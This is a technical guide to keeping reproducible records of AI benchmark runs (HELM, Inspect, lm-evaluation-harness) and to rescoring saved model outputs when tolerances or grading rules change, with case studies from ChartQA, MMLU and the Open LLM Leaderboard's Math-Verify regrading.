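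To prevent guessing, the evaluator puts a secret random value $r$ in front of the test file $T$ before hashing:

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(r \,\|\, T)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the two are joined end to end. The evaluator publishes $c$ and keeps $r$ and $T$ secret. If $r$ has 256 random bits, someone who guesses every answer correctly still cannot confirm the guess without also guessing $r$, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values. At the audit, the evaluator reveals $r$ and $T$, and the auditor recomputes $c$. The evaluator cannot switch to another test file, because that would require finding a different input with the same hash.

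An auditor has to see every question to check a single hash of the whole file. An evaluator who wants to reveal only a few questions can hash each one separately. Each question must then be hashed with its own random value, because revealing a shared value would let people test guesses about the other questions.

An evaluator could still cheat by publishing commitments to ten test sets and later revealing only the one that gave the best result, so each commitment has to state which run it belongs to. A commitment, even one published before the first test, also does not show who owns the questions or who has already seen them. For example, OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained OpenAI's ownership of the data and access to it when it announced the partnership.

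## What must be saved from each run?

A manifest can list only the files that the evaluator kept. The most important files form the run record, which contains the prompts, raw outputs, settings, versions and scores of one run. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), for example, has published such records for its evaluation framework, HELM, from the start. In 2022 it tested 30 models under the same conditions and released every prompt and completion (HELM's word for a model's reply) so that other researchers could analyse them.

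### The files in a HELM run

HELM tests one model on one scenario at a time. A scenario is a dataset with a task attached, such as answering anatomy questions from MMLU. The software loads the items, turns each into a request with a prompt and decoding settings, sends the requests to the model, and then grades the replies and averages the scores. Stanford CRFM's *Tutorial* describes the five main files that each run leaves behind:

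| File | Contents | Later check that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| run_spec.json | The choice of scenario, prompt format and graders, with their settings | Setting up a rerun |
| scenario.json | A description of the scenario | Confirming which task the model did |
| scenario_state.json | Every request to the model and every response | Rescoring, and comparing a rerun with the original reply by reply |
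| per_instance_stats.json | The scores for each item | Recomputing averages, and comparing two models question by question |
| stats.json | The scores averaged over all items | Checking the published figure |

Stanford CRFM (2025) stored a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on summarizing call-center conversations in a public folder. The folder takes up about 9 megabytes, including 6.0 megabytes of requests and responses, 1.4 megabytes of item scores and 21 kilobytes of averages. Keeping only the averages would save almost all of that space, but nobody could rescore the summaries. The test items are in instances.json, although according to the tutorial they should be in scenario.json, which has only 248 bytes here.

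Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure* explains that HELM's graders use the data in scenario_state.json, so a new grader can work from the saved file without calling the model. Besides the reply's text, Stanford CRFM's *Model request API* lists response fields for the model's reasoning, any images or audio it produced, the probability of each token, the reason the reply ended and any error. HELM also records when it sent each request, because the model behind an API may change.

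These files do not contain everything needed for a rerun. HELM saves its settings but not the code that builds prompts, contacts the model and grades replies, so the evaluator has to record the code version separately. The file run_spec.json names the model's deployment, but HELM decides which service to call by looking up that name in a configuration file when the run starts. Two people with the same run_spec.json can therefore send their requests to different hosts. Stanford CRFM's *Evaluation Run Lifecycle* presents this lookup as a convenience because it lets users choose where the model runs.

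Saved requests can also reveal mistakes in a rerun. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* provides a sample script that limits a run to 1,000 items, and replacement settings for each leaderboard. The settings for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench give a limit of 10,000, but they assign it to NUM_EVAL_INSTANCES, while the script reads MAX_EVAL_INSTANCES. Someone who pastes in these settings and changes nothing else may test only 1,000 of the benchmark's 5,619 prompts. Counting the requests in scenario_state.json would reveal the error.

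### Why a cached reply is not a rerun

HELM can store replies on the evaluator's computer and reuse them instead of sending identical requests again. This saves money if a run crashes halfway, or if the evaluator is still working on the grader and does not need new replies.

Suppose an evaluator runs the chart benchmark in March and again in June with the same cache. All 2,500 replies and the score will match, even if the provider replaced the model in May, because the second run reads every reply from the cache. HELM records whether each response was cached. A checker should count the cached responses before accepting a rerun as evidence about the model.

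A cache can also spoil repeated sampling. If an evaluator asks the same question 16 times at a temperature of 1, a simple cache returns the first reply the other 15 times, and the model appears to have no random variation. HELM's requests therefore have a field called "random", which the evaluator can change to get a new reply. Inspect includes the repetition number in its cache key, along with the model name, prompt, settings and tools. By default, it stops using a cached reply after a week. UK AISI's *Caching* recommends naming a specific model version, because with an alias the cache may return a reply from a version that the provider has already replaced.

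Another approach is to cache only requests that should always give the same reply. lmms-eval, a framework for multimodal models, follows this rule by never caching requests with a temperature above zero (*Response Cache*). Repeated samples at those temperatures are therefore generated afresh, but the cache would hide the variation at temperature zero that Thinking Machines found in its 1,000 replies about Feynman. Measuring that variation requires turning the cache off.

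### HELM's public archive

Anyone can download HELM's raw results without an account. According to Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results*, most HELM projects are a few hundred gigabytes each, and HELM Classic, the original text benchmark, is more than 5 terabytes. Users can also download a single version of a project.

The archive covers several multimodal projects, which Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists with their papers. VHELM tests models that read images, and AHELM tests models that process audio. Image2Struct tests whether a model can extract the structure of what an image shows. HEIM tests models that generate images from text.

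HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers may still fix significant bugs and accept contributions such as support for notable new models, but they will not add features to HELM or new results to its leaderboards. CRFM expects the core software to keep working for an extended period, but warns that individual models and scenarios may break as providers change their APIs and retire models.

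HELM's published scores will therefore become harder to check by rerunning. CRFM promises to keep the code and leaderboards available but makes no separate promise about the raw results, so researchers who want to rescore them should keep their own copy.

### How other frameworks store their logs

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, and describe where each framework stores its data:

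| | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files from one run | A folder of JSON files | A results file, plus a file of items for each task if the evaluator turns on sample logging | One log file |
| Replies | scenario_state.json | The item files | The log's list of samples |
| Settings | run_spec.json and the individual requests | The results file | The log's opening sections |
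| Framework version | Not in the files that the converter reads | The results file | The log's list of package versions |

An lm-evaluation-harness run leaves only the scores for each task unless the evaluator saves the item files. With these files, a checker can see the model's original response and the answer extracted from it. For multiple-choice tasks, the files contain the probability the model gave each option.

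Inspect's log starts with a status field, which UK AISI defines as "started", "success" or "error", so a reader can tell whether the run finished. Inspect saves logs in a compact binary format by default. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes commands that convert a log to JSON, which other software can read, or open only the header of a very large log.

Agent logs can become very large because each call to the model repeats the conversation so far. If an agent makes 100 calls and the conversation grows by one message each time, saving every request in full would store 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are different. UK AISI's Inspect has removed repeated messages from its logs since version 0.3.206.

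### A shared format for results

Researchers who want to combine results from several frameworks need them in one format. Every Eval Ever, the format and database that Batzner and colleagues run, describes each run in five blocks:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they also developed the model, and whether it comes from their own run or from a paper or leaderboard |
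| Model | The model, and the company that hosted it or the engine that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, token limit and other generation settings |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, and whether a lower score is better |
| Item-level data | A link to a separate file of prompts, replies, reference answers and scores, with its checksum and number of rows |

The item-level file is optional, since many published results come without one, and so are most other details. A score copied from a paper can enter the database even if the temperature is unknown, in which case the field stays empty instead of taking a default value. This policy has helped the database grow to 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many records lack the details needed for a rerun. More than 98% of the results do not identify the host or engine.

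Each run gets a random identifier rather than a fingerprint computed from its settings. Batzner and colleagues chose this because no fixed list of settings is certain to identify an evaluation. Two runs might have the same model name, prompt template and temperature but different dates in their system prompts. If the fingerprint used only those three settings, the second run would look like a duplicate of the first. Random identifiers keep the two runs distinct, and anyone who analyses the data has to decide which runs to treat as repeats.

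The results in an accepted record never change. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays in the database with a pointer to its replacement. Maintainers can also mark a record as disputed or retracted. Someone who repeats an old analysis can therefore still find the data it used.

### What a rerun of HELM uncovered

Batzner and colleagues used HELM's published records to find out why a rerun can differ from the original. They ran HELM on their own computers with three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, then matched items to the published records by a hash of the prompt and the reference answer. They counted how often the two runs gave an item the same score, which they could do for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

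The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings with a fixed seed and numbers them by position. Both runs had the same 1,000 item numbers but no prompts in common. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different pairs. If Batzner and colleagues had matched items by number, they would have compared answers to different questions. An evaluator therefore needs to save the selected items themselves, even when the seed and the full dataset are available.

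Evaluators should save each reply before any software trims it. On a test of reasoning from written rules, Pythia's published replies were all empty and scored zero. In a rerun, the model wrote text and scored slightly above zero. Both runs used greedy decoding and told the software to stop at the first line break. HELM's lower-level files show that the original replies began with a line break, so the software trimmed them to nothing. The original run apparently used the hosting company Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's transformers library. The Every Eval Ever records showed that the replies were empty, but Batzner and colleagues had to search HELM's own files and source code to find out why.

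On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores agreed for each model. HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If an item has probability $p$ of scoring 1 in any run, two independent runs give it the same score with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 92% when $p$ is 0.04 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. High agreement can therefore mean only that the model nearly always fails. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the settings specified five replies per item but the published file contains only one.

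Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia. The records did not contain enough detail about the original server to explain them.

### What an incomplete record rules out

An evaluator who saves only the verdicts can compute new averages but can't rescore the replies. Saving the extracted answer, such as the "240" in the chart item, lets them apply a new tolerance but not a new extraction rule. The full text is enough for most rescoring, but token probabilities help explain why a rerun differs. If two replies first differ where two tokens were nearly tied, rounding is a likely cause. If the original model gave its token a probability near 1, the checker should look for a different prompt, setting or model. HELM stores the probability of each token in the reply, but detecting a near-tie usually also requires the probability of the second most likely token. An evaluator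 should therefore save at least the two highest probabilities at each step where the provider makes them available.

Some scores consist entirely of probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. It is calculated as

$$\exp(L/N)$$

where $L$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities and $N$ is the length of the text. Some software counts the length in tokens and some in words. Batzner and colleagues give both figures for Llama-2-7B on the same text: 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The value of $L$ is identical. Anyone who has $L$ and both counts can convert one figure into the other, but a results table that says only "perplexity 8.79" does not allow this.

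A record also has to distinguish a missing value from a zero. The website of OpenEval, a public archive of evaluation results, shows a sample reply from Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a log probability of 0 and an empty list of tokens. A log probability of 0 would mean that the model gave its whole reply a probability of 1, so the number is almost certainly a placeholder. Similarly, if an item has no numerical score, the Every Eval Ever converter for lm-evaluation-harness gives it a score of 0 and marks it as wrong. A later reader could mistake either zero for a real measurement.

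### Agents and generated images

Graders often score the changes an agent made rather than its final message. Suppose a task asks an agent to correct a library's loan database, which gives 250 loans for March instead of 240. The agent finishes with "I have corrected the March figure," but the grader has to open the database to check. If the evaluator saved only the conversation, a later grader cannot confirm the new figure or find out whether the agent also overwrote the one for April.

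The evaluator needs to save the starting state of the environment, and the files and state the agent left at the end. A list of the changes takes less space than a full copy of the final state and is enough if someone can restore the starting state. With these records, evaluators can rescore a run when a benchmark's maintainers improve their tests.

Tool calls are the agent's requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a command line. The evaluator should save each call and its result, because the same search may return different pages next month. The saved calls can also show whether an agent found the reference answer online instead of solving the task. Every Eval Ever stores an agent's run as a conversation that includes the tool calls. Inspect's log also records the available tools, the limits on the run and the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated environment where the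 agent works).

Another essential part of the record is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. These are results from the Every Eval Ever database for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research:

| Model | Accuracy with Claude Code | Accuracy with CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

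The older model did better with CORE-Agent, but the newer one did better with Claude Code, so the model names alone are not enough to repeat either comparison. Cost can also differ between scaffolds when accuracy is the same. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both Codex and OpenClaw, but the run cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw.

An evaluator testing an image generator has to save the images, because a later grader cannot judge how well a picture matches its prompt from a text description or the earlier score. A link to the image is not enough, because the host may delete the file. The evaluator should keep the original files, since converting them to a lossy format can change the pixels a grader uses. HELM's response format has a field for generated media, and its requests record the image generation parameters.

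### Should evaluators publish item-level data?

A complete record lets the evaluator check the result later, but outsiders can do so only if they can see it. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that published scores should come with the items, the test conditions, the responses and the score for each item, wherever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, which contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Some of the data come from HELM.

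They use the archive for analyses that average scores cannot support. In one, they used results from 66 models on 567 MMLU items to calculate the correlation between a model's score on each item and its total score on the other items. A good item has a clearly positive correlation, because strong models do better on it than weak ones. One item's correlation was 0.84, but others were close to zero or negative, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer.

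The other example is a task from bAbI, an older benchmark, meant to test simple deduction. The model reads, for instance, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed, the groups largely matched the items' answers. One group contained 326 of the 332 items whose answer was "wolf", and another consisted of the 240 items whose answer was "sheep". Some models may therefore be scoring points because they tend to answer with certain animals, not because they deduce the answer.

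Both analyses need the items and the scores for each one, but neither uses the text of the replies. With the replies, researchers could test the bAbI result more directly by counting how often each model wrongly answers "wolf". The stronger reason to publish replies is that researchers can rescore them and find faults such as Pythia's empty completions, which would look like ordinary wrong answers in a table of scores.

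Developers may train a model on published test items, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its ability. Publishing the replies without the questions gives little protection, because replies often repeat the question and a strong model's replies amount to an answer key. Jiang and colleagues respond that developers can use published items to filter their training data, and that outsiders can use item-level results to investigate suspected leaks. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, so it is a weak reason to publish a test that is still secret. If the questions are already online, publishing the replies adds much less risk.

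In one HELM benchmark, the model turns a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note. According to the creators' description, which Stanford CRFM reproduces, such conversations are difficult to share ethically because of patient confidentiality. A good note repeats the patient's symptoms and history, so if the patients are real, the saved replies need as much protection as the prompts.

A log contains the full prompt, so publishing it also republishes any copyrighted article or book passage in the prompt. HELM's code uses a separate restricted folder for datasets that cannot be shared publicly, such as NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

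**Hazardous content.** Stanford CRFM's *Scenarios* describes the prompts in AIR-Bench as malicious, and a model that complies with one may give usable instructions for causing harm. CRFM still includes AIR-Bench in its public downloads. An evaluator who tests knowledge of biological weapons would have a much stronger reason to keep the replies private.

Text is usually cheap to store. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the 5 terabytes of HELM Classic costs about $100 a month, plus any download charges. Generating results again can cost far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models. They assume replies of only 20 tokens, so the true figure is probably much higher. Someone also has to convert the files for publication, check them and answer questions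 about them.

### Restricted access and delayed release

Evaluators can publish some material and restrict access to the rest. MedHELM, HELM's medical project, has three levels of access. Anyone can use the public benchmarks, researchers need credentials or approval for the gated ones, and only particular organizations can use the private ones. An approved researcher can rescore replies to a gated benchmark without making patient data public. For a private benchmark, outsiders still have to trust the organization that ran it. Jiang and colleagues point out that registering users does not remove the legal limits on what the evaluator may share.

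Another option is to release the data after a fixed delay announced in advance, such as one evaluation cycle. This keeps the questions secret while the benchmark is in use. However, a provider may retire a hosted model before the delay ends, and outsiders could then rescore the replies but not rerun the test. They would also need a hash published at the time of the run to confirm that the evaluator had not changed the files since.

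Evaluators can also publish most of the items and keep the rest secret for later tests. If a model does much better on the public items than on equally difficult secret ones, it may have trained on the public ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

Even when a benchmark is secret, the evaluator can usually publish part of the record safely at once. This part can include the settings and, for each item, a number in place of its text, the score, the length of the reply and the reason the reply ended. Outsiders can then recompute the averages, compare two models item by item and count the unfinished replies. They need access to the replies only for rescoring.

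## How are saved outputs rescored when the tolerance or grading rule changes?

Rescoring saved replies takes almost no compute if the grader is ordinary code. It is harder to show that the scores changed only because of the rule, and that the new rule is an improvement.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the outputs. Check the file of raw outputs against its checksum in the manifest, and make it read-only.
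2. Give the new grader its own version number, and keep the old grader.
3. Test the new grader on answers that people have already marked right or wrong.
4. Run the old grader again, then the new one, on every answer from every model. The old grader should reproduce the published scores exactly.
5. Read the answers whose verdicts changed.
6. Publish the old and new scores together, with the version of each grader and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

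*ChartAgent* (2025), which presents an agent that answers questions about charts, includes a test like the one in step 3. Its grader first converts answers to a standard form, so that "seven" becomes 7. The researchers checked 100 examples from each dataset by hand and found the standardized answers accurate in over 97% of cases. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, since three errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate between about 1% and 8.5%.

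The test should also include answers likely to cause errors. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) measured how well models read numbers off charts, using a single text pattern to find the numbers in each reply. The pattern reads the range "0-10" as 0 and −10, and it misreads "3.2M". A random sample of replies might contain too few ranges or abbreviations to expose these faults.

A benchmark's official grader can sometimes replace hand labels. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) tested agents that turn questions into database queries, and graded the results against reference answers that the researchers had reconstructed. The researchers then submitted some of the results to the official leaderboard, which rejected 19 answers that their own grader had accepted and accepted none that their grader had rejected. The lenient grading had added 5.7 points to one setup's score on the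 hard questions and 3.0 points to another's, which distorted the comparison between them. All 19 answers had failed an exact match and passed only because of the grader's tolerance, so answers of this kind are the first ones to check.

Step 4 covers every answer because regrading only the failures can only raise scores. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, graded 12 models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first with string-matching rules and then with a language model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under the string rules, with 75.1%. It tied for first with 98.0% when the language model grader could only accept answers the rules had rejected, and tied for seventh with 92.4% when the grader could also reject answers the rules had accepted.

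The direction of the changes in step 5 can reveal mistakes. An answer within 2% of the reference is also within 5%, so a stricter tolerance can turn right answers wrong but cannot turn wrong answers right. If any verdict changes from wrong to right under a stricter tolerance, the new grader differs in some other way too. A new extraction rule can change verdicts in both directions. If 60 of the 2,500 answers in the chart benchmark become right and 50 become wrong, the score rises by only 0.4 points although 110 verdicts changed.

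### Relative tolerance and the problem of zero

Most chart benchmarks use a relative tolerance. A prediction is correct if

$$\frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{reference}|}{|\text{reference}|} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is now the tolerance, not the temperature. These are the verdicts on five saved answers under three rules:

| Reference | Prediction | Relative error | 5% | 1% | 5%, but exact for years |
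|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 240 | 4% | right | wrong | right |
| 80 | 79.5 | 0.6% | right | right | right |
| 12 | 12 | 0% | right | right | right |
| 0 | 0.1 | undefined | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2019 (a year) | 1990 | 1.4% | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | | | **4/5** | **2/5** | **3/5** |

The formula would divide by zero for the fourth item, whose reference is 0, so the table counts any nonzero prediction as wrong. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) gets the same result by setting a minimum denominator of $10^{-8}$. The prediction of 0.1 then has a relative error of ten million and fails, while a prediction of exactly 0 has no error and passes.

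An evaluator could instead allow a fixed distance when the reference is zero, such as 1% of the chart's axis length. On an axis from 0 to 500, any answer within 5 of zero would pass, and the first score in the table would rise to 5/5. This is arguably fairer, because nobody can see a difference of 0.1 on such an axis.

Evaluators should decide this explicitly, since the software's default may be worse than either option. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, dividing 0 by 0 gives "not a number". That value fails the comparison with the tolerance, so a grader without a special case for zero would mark a correct answer of 0 wrong.

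### How ChartQAPro changed ChartQA's rule

*ChartQA* uses a measure called relaxed accuracy, which has a 5% tolerance. It took the measure from PlotQA, an earlier benchmark, to allow for small errors by software that extracted a chart's data before a model answered the question. Many current models read the image directly, but the 5% tolerance remains common. *ChartAgent* lists nine chart projects that use it.

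Answers that are not numbers have to match the reference exactly, which is hard even for people. When two crowdworkers answered the same ChartQA questions, their answers matched exactly 61% of the time. The researchers compared 500 pairs of answers by hand, ignoring typos and differences such as "3$" and "3 dollars", and found 79% agreement.

The 5% rule works poorly for years. One of ChartQA's sample questions asks in which year opinions about Brazil's economy differed most, and the answer is 2015. A grader that applies the rule to 2015 would accept every year from 1915 to 2115.

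*ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor with 1,948 questions, requires years, multiple-choice answers and true-or-false answers to match exactly, but keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers. Other text can earn partial credit, depending on how many characters would have to change. For example, "Females" instead of "Female" earns about 86%, because one character in seven is wrong.

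To apply this rule to saved ChartQA outputs, someone has to mark which reference answers are years, because a number like 2019 could be a year or a count of library loans. The published definition also leaves some cases unclear. It divides by the reference without a special case for zero, and it describes a correct number once as having an error below 5% and once as having an error of at most 5%. If the reference is 100, an answer of 95 is correct only under the second version. Anyone who wants to repeat the grading therefore needs the grading code.

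Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA and 55.8% on ChartQAPro. The two benchmarks differ in both their questions and their grading rules, so these scores can't show how much of the gap is due to the rules. Grading one set of saved answers under both rules would isolate their effect.

### Regrading 3,751 models with Math-Verify

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked open models on several benchmarks, including 1,324 of the hardest problems from the mathematics dataset MATH. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains why the company replaced the grader for these problems in February 2025 and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted.

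Each prompt contained five solved examples, and models had to copy their closing formula: "Final answer is", then the answer, then "I hope it is correct." The old grader looked for this sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference. It made mistakes at all three stages:

| Stage | Example | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | A reply that ends by putting 5 in a box, without the required sentence | Found nothing | 5 |
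| Converting it | The equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Converting it | Two intervals joined by a union sign | Found nothing | Both intervals |
| Comparing it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Different | Equal |
| Comparing it | "k = 1" and "1" | Different | Equal |

With Math-Verify, models got credit for 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because many algebra answers are sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places on the mathematics test. On the overall leaderboard, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

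The leaderboard's staff explained the old rule in the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, after the user ChuckMcSneed asked why that model's mathematics score was so low. They said that the examples in the prompt showed the required format, and that answers in another format did not count even if they were mathematically correct. They mentioned the same problem with Llama 3.1 models in a similar thread, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. A score under the old rule therefore measured both mathematical ability and how well the model followed the required format. That can be useful to someone whose software can only read answers in that format, but most readers of a mathematics ranking want to know how well the model does mathematics.

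Hugging Face does not state whether it graded saved replies or generated new ones. Its staff referred ChuckMcSneed to stored evaluation details that showed the rejected answers, so saved replies existed for at least one model. If Hugging Face ran the models again, part of each score change may have come from new replies. With greedy decoding, new replies would typically move a score on 1,324 problems by a point or less, even if a tenth of the verdicts changed. They could not explain a tripled score, but they could change the order of nearly tied models.

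An average of 61 changed verdicts for each of 3,751 models comes to at least 229,000, too many for anyone to read. An evaluator can group the changes by cause, such as boxed answers or rounded fractions, and read a sample from each group. New graders need checking too. One row of Hugging Face's own examples lists Math-Verify as reading a boxed 41 as 4, which is either a typo in the post or a fault in the grader.

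### Why LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8

Some grading rules use information that the model's text does not contain. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, gives the best-known example. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test:

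| | Original MMLU code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line of the prompt | Names the subject | Names the subject, with an extra space | Missing |
| Added labels | None | "Question:" | "Question:" and "Choices:" |
| The model's answer | The most probable of the letters A to D | The text the model generates, which should be a letter | The most probable full answer, including its letter and text |
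| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Hugging Face's table gives 63.7 as the HELM score, but the accompanying text once attributes it to the original code. The two scores are almost the same, so the discrepancy matters little.

No fixed correction can convert one column of scores into another, because the difference varies by model. Under the harness, LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower and fell behind Falcon 40B, while the much weaker GPT-NeoX 20B scored 7 or 8 points higher.

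The saved text would not help either. A reply saved by HELM might be just the letter "C", which does not show the probability the model assigned to each of the four full answers. The harness did not have the model generate any text, so there is no reply for HELM's grader to score.

Saved probabilities would help only in part. If the harness had saved a probability for each token, an evaluator could compare the four letters' probabilities, much as the original code does. But these would still depend on the harness's prompt, so the evaluator would have to run the model again with the original prompt to get the original score.

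Saved probabilities are enough to rescore answers after some smaller changes to the grading rule. The harness scores each answer by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. It can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. If one answer has a sum of −6 over 3 tokens and another has −8 over 8 tokens, the first scores higher on the sum, but the second scores higher on the average, with −1 against −2. An evaluator who saved the sums and token counts can apply either rule.

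Other changes, such as how scores are averaged, require only a record of each question's subject and whether the answer was correct. Biderman and colleagues point out that an MMLU score can be averaged over all questions or over the 57 subjects, and that this choice changes results by several percentage points.

The harness's developers later changed its MMLU code to match the original. Batzner and colleagues keep both LLaMA scores in their results database as valid records, each labeled with its framework.

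### How rescoring overturned a published claim

The first version of Carstensen's study claimed that general multimodal models all read charts better than DePlot, a smaller model built for that purpose. One of the two benchmarks was a set of 529 charts from PlotQA. For 427 of them, all horizontal bar charts, the grader compared the replies with the labels of the bars, which were years, instead of their lengths.

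The general models scored 86% to 99%, mostly for including a column of years in their replies. The 5% tolerance helped hide the mistake because almost any two recent years are within 5% of each other. Claude models found the errors when Carstensen had them review the paper and its code.

Carstensen had saved the replies and regraded them against the correct numbers. The new scores ranged from 57% to 89%. DePlot scored 87%, ahead of four of the six general models and level with or slightly behind the other two, and Carstensen withdrew the claim. A rerun would have had to leave out one of the tested models, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because Google had scheduled it to shut down on 25 May 2026.

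For the other benchmark, ChartX, Carstensen stored only the numbers extracted from the general models' replies, so nobody can check whether a model matched each number to the right label. DePlot begins each reply with a title, which Carstensen removed before grading so that a number in the title would not count as an error. This raised DePlot's score from 72.8% to 74.3%. Carstensen could not remove any titles from the general models' replies in the same way, because the full text had not been saved.

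### What rescoring cannot repair

Logging software can cut a reply short, as a token limit can. The software Pall used saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on the script. Of the 4,128 answers to questions that were not yes-or-no, 13% were exactly as long as the character limit and may have lost their endings. The files also did not record why each reply ended, so Pall could not tell how many the token limit had already cut short.

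Pall first repeated the analysis on the 190 questions where no model's answer had reached the saving limit, and the main result held. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was still last under the string rules and among the best under the combined rules. Pall then reran 11 of the 12 models with complete logs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer accessible. Ten scores moved by no more than 4.2 points, but DeepSeek's rose by 10.6. Some of these changes may have other causes, because the rerun also used a different token limit and, for five models, a different service.

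A new rule can also be unfair to answers that followed the original instructions. Suppose the prompt for the chart benchmark tells the model to round to the nearest ten, and the reference value is 247. The model answers 250, as instructed, which is an error of 1.2%. That answer passes at a tolerance of 5% or 2% but fails at 1%. A fair test at 1% would require rerunning the model with a new prompt that asks for the exact value.

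Other instructions can cause the same problem. In Pall's benchmark, the prompt for calculation questions included an instruction to show the steps. One stage of the grader accepts an answer only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the reference. A model that shows its steps adds more numbers and fails this stage, although another stage may still accept its answer. Evaluators should therefore check the instructions in the saved prompt before tightening a rule.

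### Choosing the rule after seeing the scores

Rescoring is so cheap that an evaluator can try many rules and publish the one that favours a particular model. Carstensen's corrected PlotQA results show how much the tolerance alone can matter:

| Model | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **82.8** | **86.0** | **89.2** | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | **92.1** |
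| DePlot | **82.8** | 85.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 |

DePlot ties for first at a 1% tolerance, Gemini leads at 2% and 5%, and Claude leads at 10%. The gap between Gemini and Claude at 5% is too small to be meaningful, but Claude is clearly behind DePlot at 1% and clearly ahead of it at 10%. Among the values each model got within 5%, DePlot's had a median error of 0.05%, compared with 0.12% to 0.98% for the general models, so a strict tolerance favours DePlot.

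Carstensen discloses that the 5% tolerance was chosen after some results were known. Because 5% is the usual tolerance for chart benchmarks, it is less likely to have been chosen to produce a particular result. But the comparison between DePlot and the two strongest general models still depends on the tolerance.

Evaluators can fix the rule before the first run by publishing the grader's code with a dated hash, as with a secret test set. The purpose of the test should determine the tolerance. Carstensen's tool collects numbers for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many medical studies. Suppose two groups of patients have means of 20 and 22 with a standard deviation of 5, so the standardized difference between them is 0.40. If a model misreads the two means by 5% in opposite directions, the difference becomes either −0.02 or 0.82. A 5% tolerance would mark both readings correct,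 even though together the errors could reduce the effect to almost zero or about double it.

Fixing the rule in advance is a disadvantage if the rule turns out to be faulty. Hugging Face would not have helped its leaderboard's readers by continuing to reject boxed answers for consistency. Evaluators can correct such faults without favouring a model if they hide the models' names from the people who decide which answers are right. As in step 4, they should check accepted answers as well as rejected ones.

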